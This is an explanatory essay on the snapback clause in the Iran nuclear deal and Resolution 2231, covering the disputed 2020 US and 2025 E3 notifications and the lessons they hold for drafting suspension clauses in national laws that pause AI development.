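# Snapback Clauses and Who May Declare a Defection: The Iran Sanctions Dispute and Its Lessons for AI Halt Laws

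## What a snapback clause is and what the Iran nuclear deal promised

A snapback clause restores an earlier measure, such as a tariff or a set of sanctions, once someone declares that the other side has broken an agreement. The best-documented example comes from Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, the United Nations lifted its sanctions, and a clause in the accompanying UN resolution allowed those sanctions to be restored. The United States invoked the clause in 2020, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom (known together as the E3) invoked it in 2025. Both times, other governments said the declaration was void, and the dispute over the second one continues.

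AI halt laws could have the same problem. Here, an AI halt law means a national law that forbids or pauses the development of AI systems above a stated level. A legislature worried about being overtaken might add a suspension clause, which lifts the country's own halt once another state is found to have resumed development. But someone has to make that finding, and others may dispute it. The Iran case is a long record of governments disputing such findings.

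### A car tariff and five questions

A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "snap-back" is generally a tariff term (openparliament.ca). In a free trade agreement with Korea, for example, the United States lowered its tariff on Korean passenger cars, and Korea promised, among other things, not to introduce new taxes based on engine size. The Office of the US Trade Representative describes an expedited process meant to settle disputes about cars within six months. If a panel finds that Korea has broken one of its promises, the United States may restore its pre-agreement tariff.

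The drafters of a snapback clause must decide five things: who declares a breach, what counts as one, what proof and earlier steps the declaration requires, what happens by default if nobody can agree, and how to undo the effect later. The answers for Korean cars are fairly mild. A panel finds the breach, and the aggrieved government then decides whether to act. A breach can be a broken promise or "nullification or impairment", the trade term for the loss of a benefit that a country had reason to expect from the deal. If nobody acts, the lower tariff stays.

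Defection means conduct by one side that breaks the bargain on which the other side's restraint depends. The declarer is the person, state or body whose statement that a defection has occurred sets the clause in motion, and standing is the legal entitlement to make that statement. Some clauses name no declarer and have a self-executing trigger, which takes effect when a fact occurs. A certification trigger takes effect only when a named official formally states that the fact has occurred. People can still disagree about whether the fact has occurred, and a self-executing clause, though it looks simpler, gives them no way to settle whose view counts.

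A declarer can also be wrong, either by declaring a breach that did not happen (a false alarm) or by failing to declare one that did (a missed defection). Stricter standards of proof usually reduce false alarms but lead to more missed defections.

The Iran clause differs from the Korean one in nearly every way. A single state could start the process if it believed Iran had broken its commitments, without a panel ruling against Iran. If the Security Council deadlocked, the old sanctions returned, whereas a deadlock over cars under the Korean clause leaves the concession in place. The complaining state could stop the process within thirty days by telling the Council that the parties had resolved the issue. After that, only a new Council decision could lift the sanctions again.

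### What Iran gave up, and what it got

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning the uranium as a gas in centrifuges. A power station needs only a few per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. So a state can insist that its enrichment is peaceful, as Iran always has, and still leave others worried.

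In 1970 Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from declared sites to other uses. The IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking that agreement, and the Council passed six resolutions against Iran between 2006 and 2010. The resolutions included a binding order to suspend enrichment and bans on heavy-water reactor work, plutonium reprocessing and nuclear investment abroad, according to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, interviewed for Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. Their other measures covered ballistic missiles, conventional arms, and related financial services and transport, according to Weller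 (2020), in *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback*.

The sanctions slowed the programme without stopping it. Iran was still improving its ability to make bomb material, and American and Israeli officials were planning for a possible attack, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2023) recounts. The deal of 14 July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was the alternative. Its text is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), and it is unusually specific about Iran's side:

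- For ten years Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of the basic IR-1 type, at its Natanz plant.
- For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the product, selling or diluting any excess.
- It would stop enriching at its second site, Fordow, also for fifteen years, and turn the place into a research centre.
- It would rebuild the Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and fill the openings in the old reactor vessel with concrete.

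Iran accepted much more inspection than ordinary safeguards require. It agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the IAEA inspect more places and demand more information, so that it can look for undeclared sites as well as count material at declared ones. Inspectors would track uranium from the ore plants for 25 years and centrifuge rotors for 20, both longer than the limits on enrichment itself. The IAEA's director general would also report to the Council at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern.

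In return, the UN ended its six resolutions. The European Union promised to terminate many sanctions, including those on Iranian banks, oil and shipping. The United States promised to "cease the application" of a similar list, and to license imports of Iranian carpets and foodstuffs. "Cease the application" was a weaker promise than "terminate" because it left American statutes on the books. President Trump used no snapback clause when he restored the American sanctions in August 2018, because a government can reimpose its own sanctions by its own decision. The clause mattered for the UN sanctions, which bind every member state.

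Some UN restrictions stayed in place temporarily. The arms embargo would expire after five years and the missile restrictions after eight. After ten years, on what the deal called Termination Day, the whole resolution would lapse and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. Weller explains these expiry dates as reassurance for Iran, because they required no vote that other states, particularly the United States, could obstruct. The snapback reassured the other side, which also distrusted the Council's future votes, by making the return of sanctions automatic.

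UN sanctions relief depended on inspectors' findings, but rival governments could judge for themselves whether Iran had forfeited it. Relief began only when the IAEA reported, on 16 January 2016, that Iran had carried out a list of specified steps. A participant state could start the snapback without an IAEA finding by notifying the Security Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance", the deal's phrase for a breach grave enough to restore sanctions. Governments dispute what the state had to do before notifying the Council.

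### A plan and not a treaty

The JCPOA is a technically detailed political plan rather than a treaty. Weller attributes this to the difficulty the American administration would have had getting a treaty through the Senate, where ratification takes a two-thirds majority, and to Iran's sensitivity about its sovereignty. The text therefore refers to "voluntary measures" on both sides.

The Council adopted the resolution's key paragraphs under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions, and members must carry out such decisions. The resolution was therefore binding, but at least one of the governments that negotiated the plan regarded the plan itself as non-binding, and much of the later trouble comes from this mismatch. A treaty would normally include terms for withdrawal, but the JCPOA has none, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and Resolution 2231 doesn't specify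 what happens to the snapback if one of the six powers stops performing. When the United States withdrew in 2018, neither text settled whether it still had the right to complain.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the plan was legally binding or only a political commitment. Sedehi argues in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that the preamble, in which the parties "commit to implement this JCPOA in good faith", shows that they intended to be bound, whatever the plan was called. That is a reasonable reading of one sentence, but it fits poorly with the negotiators' careful description of the measures as voluntary.

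The parties also wrote that the deal should set no precedent for any other state or for international law. It therefore does not bind anyone drafting an AI law, but drafters can still learn from how its provisions worked when the parties were in dispute.

### How the Security Council votes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs at least nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, and the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

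A draft can therefore fail because it gets fewer than nine votes or because a permanent member vetoes it. In August 2020 the United States proposed to keep the arms embargo on Iran beyond its expiry date. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, which left the draft seven votes short, so no veto was necessary. On 17 September 2026 a draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions won eleven votes, two more than the minimum, but Russia and China vetoed it, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports.

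The negotiators in 2015 were worried about the second kind of failure. If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then cheated, new sanctions would need a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Davenport told Just Security that this concern was the reason for the snapback. So the drafters had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continuation, and the sanctions would return by default. Lawyers call this power a reverse veto. Russia and China knowingly gave up their ability to shield Iran from the old sanctions. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 20 July 2015.

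### From the deal to the deadlock

Iran was keeping its commitments when the United States withdrew, and it went on keeping them for about a year. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Iran and the six powers conclude the JCPOA; the Security Council endorses it in Resolution 2231 | UN Security Council |
| 8 May 2018 | The United States withdraws from the deal | Weller |
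| July 2019 | The IAEA begins to verify that Iran is exceeding some of the limits | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 August 2020 | The United States declares significant non-performance; nearly all the Council rejects its right to do so | Weller |
| June 2025 | Israel and then the United States strike Iranian nuclear sites | Sedehi |
| 28 August 2025 | The E3 declare significant non-performance | Just Security |
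| 18 October 2025 | Scheduled end of Resolution 2231 | Just Security |
| 2026 | Council members remain split over whether the sanctions exist, and the sanctions committee cannot work | The National |

The E3 made their declaration 51 days before the clause was due to expire, and the process takes 30 days. If they had waited until late September, they would have lost the option. This partly explains why they acted while talks with Iran were still possible, since a deadline on the right to complain puts pressure on the declarer to complain before it passes.

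The E3 say the UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. Russia, China and Iran hold that the E3's declaration was invalid, that the resolution ran its full term, and that the sanctions ended permanently three weeks later. No court has ruled on the dispute.

The state of Iran's nuclear programme has become harder to establish. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far beyond anything the deal allowed. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In November 2026 the agency was still asking for access to the main sites and could not say what had happened to that stock, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Hardly anyone doubts that Iran exceeded the deal's limits, and the dispute has been over who was entitled to declare it and with what legal effect.

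### Burdening the accused and freeing the accuser

Like the Iran snapback, a suspension clause in an AI halt law takes effect after a declaration of defection. The snapback reimposes sanctions on the accused, while a suspension clause frees the accuser from the halt.

The declaration by Britain, France and Germany (the E3) was meant to reimpose the arms embargo and the enrichment ban on Iran, but it lifted no restrictions on the E3 themselves. Under an AI halt law with a suspension clause, a government that declares that a rival has resumed AI development frees its own laboratories to do the same, which they may have been asking for. That government also depends much less on other states. UN sanctions work only as far as other states enforce them, so a declaration nobody believes achieves little. A suspension clause takes effect at home, so the laboratories can start work the next morning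 even if every foreign government thinks the accusation is false.

The JCPOA had a little of both. Under paragraph 36, a participant still dissatisfied at the end of the dispute procedure could notify the Security Council, stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", or do both. Iran had also put on record that it would treat any return of American sanctions as grounds to stop performing. This amounted to a suspension clause under which Iran could itself declare a defection, and Iran effectively used it when it began reducing its compliance in 2019. The E3 rejected the reductions, saying that Iran had not first exhausted the dispute procedure. Sedehi notes that Iran, Russia and China raised the same objection against the E3 in 2025.

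## How the Iran snapback works, step by step

The snapback has two stages. The first is the dispute procedure that Iran and the Europeans accused each other of skipping. The parties to the deal follow it under paragraph 36 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), and it lasts up to 35 days unless they agree to extend it. The second stage takes place at the Security Council under paragraphs 10 to 15 of Resolution 2231 and lasts 30 days.

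### Up to 35 days among the parties

A complaint goes first to the Joint Commission, where all the parties to the deal have a seat. Iran can complain about any of the others, and any of them can complain about Iran. The Commission has 15 days to settle the matter. After that, any party that thinks the problem remains can refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days.

The accuser or the accused can also ask for an Advisory Board, with one member appointed by each side and a third who is independent. The Board has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. It can work alongside the ministers or in place of them, so the two stages together add 15 days rather than 30. The Commission then has up to five days to consider the opinion, bringing the total to 35 days.

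Nobody in this process can dismiss a complaint. The accuser may go to the Security Council if it is not satisfied that the issue has been resolved and considers it significant non-performance. Iran could insist on a hearing before the ministers and the Board, but it could not extend the talks alone, because giving the Commission or the ministers more time required consensus and the accuser could refuse.

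If the accuser agrees to more time, though, the 35-day limit has very little effect. The E3 referred Iran to the Commission on 14 January 2020. By early February, the parties had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to a flow chart by Iran Watch. The issue was still unresolved in October 2023, according to *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The deal does not limit the number or length of extensions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* identifies the duty of good faith as the check on abuse.

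Russia's acting envoy to the UN, Polyanskiy (2025), complained in *Letter dated 11 August 2025* that paragraph 36 also leaves open when the countdown begins, whether to count calendar days or working days, and how a complaint moves from one stage to the next. These are fair criticisms of the drafting. But Russia concluded that the parties had to fill the gaps by consensus before anyone could start the procedure. Iran was one of those parties, so it could have blocked every complaint against itself. A central argument in 2025 was whether an accuser had to complete the paragraph 36 steps at all before going to the Council.

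### Thirty days at the Security Council

The Council's deadline starts to run when it receives a notification from a "JCPOA participant State". The word "State" excludes the European Union, although the deal itself would have let any participant notify the Council. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, suggests that the drafters may have hesitated to treat the EU like a state, or may have thought the point unimportant because France, Germany and the United Kingdom could each give notice anyway.

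That leaves seven countries, according to Galbraith's abstract, published in International Law Reporter (2015). The seventh is Iran, since paragraph 10 lists it among the participants. Iran could in theory have started the snapback, but that would only have brought back the sanctions against it. If the other side broke the deal, Iran's useful remedy was to stop carrying out its own commitments.

After a notification, any member of the Council has ten days to propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does, the Council's president, who changes every month, must propose one. The Council must vote within 30 days of the notification. It said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board, but it did not bind itself to follow either. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the thirtieth day, the old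 sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

The deal's own summary of the procedure, in paragraph 37, omits the president's duty to propose a resolution. This duty helps the accused state, because sanctions relief survives only if the Council votes to keep it, and the duty guarantees that there will be a resolution to vote on. The accuser doesn't need a vote, because under paragraph 12 the sanctions return if the Council "does not adopt" a resolution, even if the president refused to propose one.

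The National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, predicted in *Iran and the UN “Snapback” Deadline* that the Europeans would act before Russia took over the Security Council presidency in October 2025. They did, but under the wording of paragraph 12, a Russian president of the Council could not have stopped the sanctions through delay alone. A president can, however, deny that a valid notification has arrived, as happened to the United States in 2020. The resolution has no procedure for settling that disagreement.

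### The reverse veto

The Council's ordinary voting rules apply to the draft that would continue the relief, so it needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. The table compares it with a draft to impose new sanctions:

| What happens in the Council | Draft to impose new sanctions | Draft to continue relief after a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more votes in favour, no permanent member against | Sanctions begin | Relief continues |
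| Nine or more votes in favour, a permanent member against | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine votes in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| No vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Any permanent member of the Security Council can protect an accused state from ordinary sanctions by vetoing them. Under the snapback, Russia and China can do little for that state beyond voting yes on the resolution to keep sanctions lifted and looking for seven more yes votes.

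The state that accuses Iran may also vote on the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain decisions about peaceful settlement, but that rule does not apply to decisions under Article 41, on which the snapback is based. Britain or France can therefore notify the Council and then veto the draft. Germany can notify the Council but has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to veto the draft, or the draft to receive fewer than nine votes.

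"Reverse veto" has another meaning in the legal literature, where Galbraith uses it for a permanent member's power to keep an existing resolution in force by vetoing its repeal. The United States held that power over the Iran sanctions throughout the negotiations, so Iran could not get them lifted without American consent. The snapback restores this power, because once the old resolutions return, any of the five permanent members can veto their repeal.

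### Where the idea came from

The Council's rules make resolutions hard to pass and usually hard to undo. Soon after the Cold War, the legal scholar David Caron proposed that the Council make a resolution easier to end by writing into it a time limit or a different voting rule for ending the measure. Three days after the Council's vote, Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, connected Caron's proposal to the snapback.

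Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination", a provision that lets a named actor end a resolution's main terms. The snapback qualifies because it ends the relief in Resolution 2231, which revives the earlier sanctions. The Council had nearly always given its resolutions an expiry date or left them open-ended, but Galbraith found a few precedents. In 1999 the Council decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the UN secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. A 1994 resolution on the former Yugoslavia came closer to a snapback. It suspended some sanctions for 100 days if the chairmen of an international conference certified specified facts, and the suspension could end within five days if the secretary-general made certain findings.

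In those cases the declarer was an international official. For Iran, the Council gave the role, with a looser standard, to governments that had a large stake in the result. Galbraith argues that a flexible standard gives its holder more bargaining power than a strict one. It is fairly easy to tell whether somebody has handed over a particular man. "Significant non-performance" leaves much more room for judgment, so a state with the right to declare it can demand concessions in return for holding back. The E3 did this in the summer of 2025. In a statement reprinted in *The Iran Snapback Mechanism* (Berendsen, 2025), they described their offer to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks, met its obligations to the nuclear inspectors and dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium.

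Iran may have accepted the snapback because it badly wanted sanctions relief and the United States could otherwise keep the existing sanctions in force. Polyanskiy recalls that the negotiators added the clause at the final stage of the talks, and he takes Iran's consent as proof that it meant to comply. Perhaps it did, but it might have accepted the clause whatever it intended. Galbraith notes that an easy exit can make a hesitant permanent member accept stronger terms. The clause also helped President Obama at home, where he told Americans in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own".

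Some legal doubt remains about giving such a power to a single state. Danesh Sarooshi, whom Galbraith cites, has argued that the UN's founders always intended the permanent members to have a veto over any decision that a threat to peace has ended. On that view the Council should not delegate the decision, though Sarooshi concedes that his theory fits awkwardly with practice. Caron thought special voting rules for ending a resolution were lawful, but he did not examine the limits on delegation. All fifteen Council members sponsored the draft in July 2015, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2015), and Galbraith found that none questioned the clause's legality in their speeches. Russia later argued mostly about how the E3 used the snapback and whether they still had the right to use it.

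### What returns and what survives

Paragraph 12 brings back all the provisions of the six old resolutions at once. A smaller breach does not carry a smaller penalty unless the Council votes for one. The paragraph also cancels the ten-year expiry date, so the restored sanctions have no scheduled end. Polyanskiy objected, correctly, that Resolution 2231 contains no provision for lifting them a second time.

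The accuser can still call off the process within the 30 days, and sanctions relief then continues without a vote. But the accuser cannot pause the countdown during talks, and the resolution leaves unclear what happens if three states notify together and only one is satisfied.

Paragraph 14 shields contracts that companies signed before the sanctions return, but only if the work under them is consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the old resolutions. Read literally, the last condition removes much of the protection. Suppose that after the UN arms embargo expired in 2020, a company agreed to sell tanks to Iran. The sale was allowed at the time, but the restored embargo forbids it, so the company could not rely on paragraph 14 to deliver the tanks once the embargo returned. Paragraph 15 adds that the Council does not intend to harm firms for their earlier lawful business, and it encourages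 governments to consult each other about any such harm.

A few exemptions outlast the snapback because they help contain the nuclear programme. For example, governments may still help Iran exchange its excess enriched uranium for natural uranium or rebuild the Arak reactor to the agreed design.

The Council also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat the return of UN sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop performing its commitments. An accuser therefore risked losing whatever limits Iran still observed. By 2025 Iran had already exceeded many of them, so the warning was less of a deterrent. That October, Iran International reports, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told the UN that Iran would no longer carry out any of its remaining commitments. He gave the expiry of Resolution 2231 as the reason; citing the return of sanctions would have meant conceding that they had returned.

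### The calendar from 28 August 2025

The deal took effect on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Council endorsed it on 20 July. Resolution 2231 was due to expire ten years later, on 18 October 2025. Under paragraph 9, only the return of the old sanctions cancels the expiry, so an accuser had to leave the full 30 days before that date.

Here is how the procedure runs from the E3's notification, taking the notification as valid:

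| Date | Step | Does anyone have to act for sanctions to return? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August (day 0) | A participant state notifies the Council | Yes, the accuser |
| 7 September (day 10) | Last day for a member to propose continuing the relief before the duty passes to the president | No |
| 8 September onwards | The president, then South Korea, must propose a draft if no member has | No |
| 27 September (day 30) | Last day for the Council to vote or for the accuser to withdraw | Only if a draft has nine votes: a permanent member must then vote against it |
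| 28 September, 00:00 GMT | The old resolutions apply again (8 p.m. on 27 September in New York) | No |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 would have expired | No, the sanctions have already returned |

Snapback therefore always requires one act, and requires a second only if Iran's supporters can find nine votes. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions until 18 April 2026 received only four votes in the Council, with nine against and two abstentions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025).

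The E3 had almost three weeks to spare. A notification on 16 September would have brought the sanctions back at the start of 17 October, a day before the expiry. A notification on 17 September would have set their return for the start of 18 October, the expiry date itself, and lawyers could have argued over which came first because paragraph 8 doesn't give an hour for the expiry. A notification on 18 September would have been too late. An accuser who also meant to use all 35 days of the deal's own procedure had to complain to the Joint Commission by 12 August.

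## Who may declare, and the American attempt of 2020

The thirty-day countdown starts only when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Security Council. The United States sent a notification in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Resolution 2231 has no rule on whether a state that has left is still a participant, or on who decides when governments disagree.

### From a failed vote to a claimed snapback

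The United States wanted to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran indefinitely beyond its expiry on 18 October 2020. On 14 August, only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the American draft, China and Russia voted against it, and the other eleven members abstained (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020, *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*). The E3 abstained, although they too worried about Iran buying more weapons. They had suggested extensions of six months or a year, but no version was acceptable to both the United States and either Russia or China.

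Six days later the American ambassador forwarded a notification from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo (Craft, 2020, *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*). It listed six ways Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, including enrichment above 3.67 per cent, enrichment at Fordow and a surplus of heavy water. Pompeo cited an IAEA report from June for each. He also complained about Iranian missile launches and arms shipments, but conceded that these had no bearing on whether Iran was meeting its commitments under the deal.

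The list of Iran's breaches was hard to dispute. By September the IAEA was reporting a stock of enriched uranium nearly ten times the limit. Pompeo evidently expected objections to the United States' right to declare a breach, because he wrote that it was acting "as one of the JCPOA participants identified in paragraph 10".

The E3 replied the same day that the notification had no effect because the United States had left the deal. Gowan and colleagues think this reply emboldened other Council members to object in writing. Thirteen of the fifteen members eventually sent letters of opposition to the Council's president, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). Only the United States and the Dominican Republic did not.

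Indonesia held the presidency in August. At a meeting on the Middle East on 25 August, Russia asked how Indonesia would handle the American letter. The Indonesian ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, answered that he could take no further action because the members did not agree. Niger took over on 1 September and stood by that answer, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move on Iran* (2020).

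American diplomats lobbied both presidents to propose a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, so that the United States could veto it, but neither did. On 31 August the United States vetoed an Indonesian resolution on counter-terrorism, and other members took this partly as punishment.

On 19 September Pompeo announced that "virtually all UN sanctions have returned", and the United States threatened to penalise countries that failed to enforce them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. An American letter to the Council, summarised in Security Council Report's *S/2020/927* (2020), gave the date as 20 September. Both dates refer to the same moment, since midnight Greenwich Mean Time fell on the evening of the 19th in New York. Israel was one of the few countries to back the American position. The E3 declared on 20 September that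 the notification was "incapable of having legal effect".

### The case for a permanent right

The day after the notification, Craft sent the UN secretary-general a legal memorandum (Craft, 2020, *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*). Its argument rests on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the parties to the deal, including the United States, and labels them "the 'JCPOA participants'" in brackets. The United States read this label as a defined term, as in a contract, with a meaning that is "fixed in content and fixed over time" and carries over into paragraph 11, which grants the right to start the snapback.

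To support this, the State Department's lawyers argued that the drafters could easily have reserved the right for states "currently" participating, or for states that were keeping their own promises, but did neither. The drafters had added the word "State" in paragraph 11, which kept the EU from using the snapback, so they had evidently thought about who should hold the right and knew how to narrow it. The lawyers added that the Council would have had no reason to define "participant" at all if the list in paragraph 10 had no bearing on paragraph 11.

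The lawyers then argued that the resolution was separate from the deal. The JCPOA was a set of non-binding political commitments, so the United States could stop performing them without breaking international law. The Council had "endorsed" the deal and "called upon" states to support it, whereas it used "decides" when it meant to create a legal duty. The lawyers pointed to other political documents that the Council had endorsed without making them binding, such as the Minsk package on eastern Ukraine. Leaving the deal therefore did not affect rights under the resolution, and only the Council could change the resolution.

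To illustrate the last point, the memorandum cited a resolution on Mali from the same year, in which the Council named the government and two coalitions of armed groups as "the Malian parties" and urged them to act. The lawyers argued that no single country could announce that one of the three was no longer a party.

The best defence of the American reading came from Richard Goldberg, a former National Security Council official, in *Debunking the Legal Argument Against a U.S. Snapback* (2020), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. Goldberg asks why the drafters defined "JCPOA participants" if everyone could tell at any moment who was participating. Larry Johnson, a former UN assistant secretary-general for legal affairs, had argued that paragraph 10 cannot create rights because it merely "encourages" the participants to do something. Goldberg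 answers that the verb applies to what the participants should do, not to who they are. This seems right, because a definition in a non-binding paragraph can still control the meaning of a binding one.

Goldberg adds that it doesn't matter whether the drafters foresaw an American withdrawal, though he thinks they probably meant the right to be unconditional, because President Obama had promised that no other state could block it. Obama's promise is weak evidence of what the other fourteen Council members agreed to, but it points to the strongest practical argument for a fixed list. The clause was meant to work even when most of the Council opposed it. If a state's standing depends on whether it is still participating properly, the accused and its friends can challenge the accuser's standing instead of answering the accusation, which a fixed list would prevent.

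### The case that the right ended in 2018

Twenty-two international lawyers replied in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020) that the resolution had never made anyone a participant. They argued that the United States became a participant by joining the deal, that the Council then gave participants certain rights, and that the United States lost those rights when it left the deal.

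This can be true even though the name stays on the list. Suppose a chess club hires a hall under an agreement that lists eight people as "the members" and lets any member cancel the booking. One of them resigns from the club. Nobody amends the agreement, but few people would let him cancel the booking two years later. The list identified the members when the club hired the hall, without guaranteeing that they would always be members.

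Paragraph 10 gives this reading some support. It encourages the participants to resolve their disputes through the deal's own procedures, which, as Weller points out, are open only to states still in the deal. By 2020 the United States had no seat on the Joint Commission, so on the American reading the Council was encouraging a "participant" to use a process that was no longer open to it. This is a problem for the American case but doesn't defeat it, because the paragraph doesn't require participants to use the procedures.

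The Mali comparison is also weaker than it looks. The Council was asking the Malian parties to do things, and it makes sense that nobody can remove a name from a list of parties with responsibilities. The snapback, however, is a power, and the holder of a power can usually give it up. The United States also left the deal by its own decision, rather than being removed by an outsider.

American officials had said clearly that the United States had left the deal. The presidential memorandum of 8 May 2018 is titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA", and Trump announced that day that he was ending American participation. *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, by the former American ambassadors Pickering and Luers, collects further statements. In August 2018 the United States told the International Court of Justice that it had decided "to cease participation in the JCPOA". More damaging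 still, John Bolton, then the national security adviser, told reporters on the day of the withdrawal that the United States was not using Resolution 2231 because "we're out of the deal". In 2020, after leaving office, Bolton called the American position "legally incorrect".

The State Department answered that all of this concerned the deal, and that none of the withdrawal documents mentioned the resolution. This position is consistent if the two texts are as separate as the memorandum claims. But Bolton's remark suggests that at least one senior official had understood leaving the deal to mean giving up the snapback.

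Pickering and Luers also invoke estoppel, a rule that stops a state from contradicting its earlier statements once others have relied on them. They assert that Iran and the remaining participants relied on the American withdrawal. These governments probably took the withdrawal seriously, but it is harder to show that any of them acted differently because it thought the United States had lost its snapback right. Pickering and Luers add that a state which broke its own commitments cannot complain about Iran's breaches, an objection that Russia and China later raised against the E3.

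Weller argues mainly that the snapback's purpose is to enforce the deal from within, and that a state outside the deal should not be able to use it to destroy the deal. The twenty-two lawyers reach the same conclusion with a more technical argument. The International Court of Justice said in its 2010 Kosovo opinion that the rules for interpreting treaties can guide the reading of Council resolutions, alongside other factors. The lawyers infer that a reader should consider the resolution's aims and how states behaved afterwards. The United States had attended no meetings under the deal since May 2018, and by Iran's count it had imposed 129 sanctions by May 2020.

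The lawyers overreach in two places. They call it absurd to suppose that the Council would let a state keep its rights after leaving the deal. But a government that expected Iran to cheat might well have wanted and bargained for a right that survived its own exit. It would still be odd for Iran, Russia and China to give the power to end the deal to a government with no remaining commitments under it. The lawyers also argue that the resolution bound the United States to carry out the deal, because they read "calls upon" as language of obligation. The State Department noted that other governments had defended Iran's missile tests on the ground that "calls upon" creates no obligation. The phrase must have the same force for American sanctions as for Iranian missiles.

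In Völkerrechtsblog's *The U.S. v. the rest of the world*, Jan-Phillip Graf examines both readings and finds the American one convincing at first sight but wrong. He relies partly on grammar, since "participant" in paragraph 11 describes the state and so suggests one that is taking part. His reading is better on balance because it gives the word its ordinary meaning and fits the clause's purpose. Still, the drafters could have settled the matter by writing either "current participant", as the State Department observed, or "whether or not it remains in the deal".

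An international agreement to halt AI development could easily have the same gap. If it names its founding states as those who may declare a defection, one of them might resume development, leave the agreement, and then accuse another founder of cheating.

### A notification without an umpire

Gowan and colleagues wrote at the time that no person or body in the UN could rule on whether the American notification was valid. The International Court of Justice might have given an opinion if the Council had asked, but that could have taken months, and the countdown lasted thirty days. In practice, the notification's validity therefore depended on whether others acted as if the countdown had started.

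No member proposed a draft to continue the sanctions relief. Under the resolution's timetable, the duty to propose one therefore fell to the Council's president, which was Indonesia on 31 August, the last day of its presidency, and then Niger. A president who proposed the draft would have conceded that the Council had received a valid notification. The United States would then have vetoed the draft, and the sanctions would have returned after a recorded vote. Neither president proposed one, and both thereby treated the thirty days as never having begun.

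The American lawyers had prepared for this. Their memorandum points out that the sanctions return even if nobody proposes a draft. On that reading the presidents' refusal was pointless, and an American veto would have added only, as some diplomats saw it, a show of procedural legitimacy. So both sides could look at the same events and find their own position confirmed:

| What happened in 2020 | If the notification was valid | If the notification was void |
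|---|---|---|
| No member proposed continuing the relief by 30 August | The president had to propose it | Nobody had to propose anything |
| Indonesia and Niger proposed nothing | They neglected a duty, and the sanctions returned anyway | They were right |
| Thirty days passed | The old sanctions applied again | The relief continued |
| The UN secretariat gave the sanctions no support | States still had to enforce them | There was nothing to support |
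| 18 October arrived | The arms embargo stayed in force | The arms embargo expired |

The secretariat helps the Council run its sanctions by supporting the committees, the panels of experts and the public lists of people under sanctions. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the Council that there "would appear to be uncertainty" about whether the process had begun, and that he would provide no such support "pending clarification", according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington* reports that he pointed out that neither the Council nor its president had acted on the American letter, and that most members denied it was a notification.

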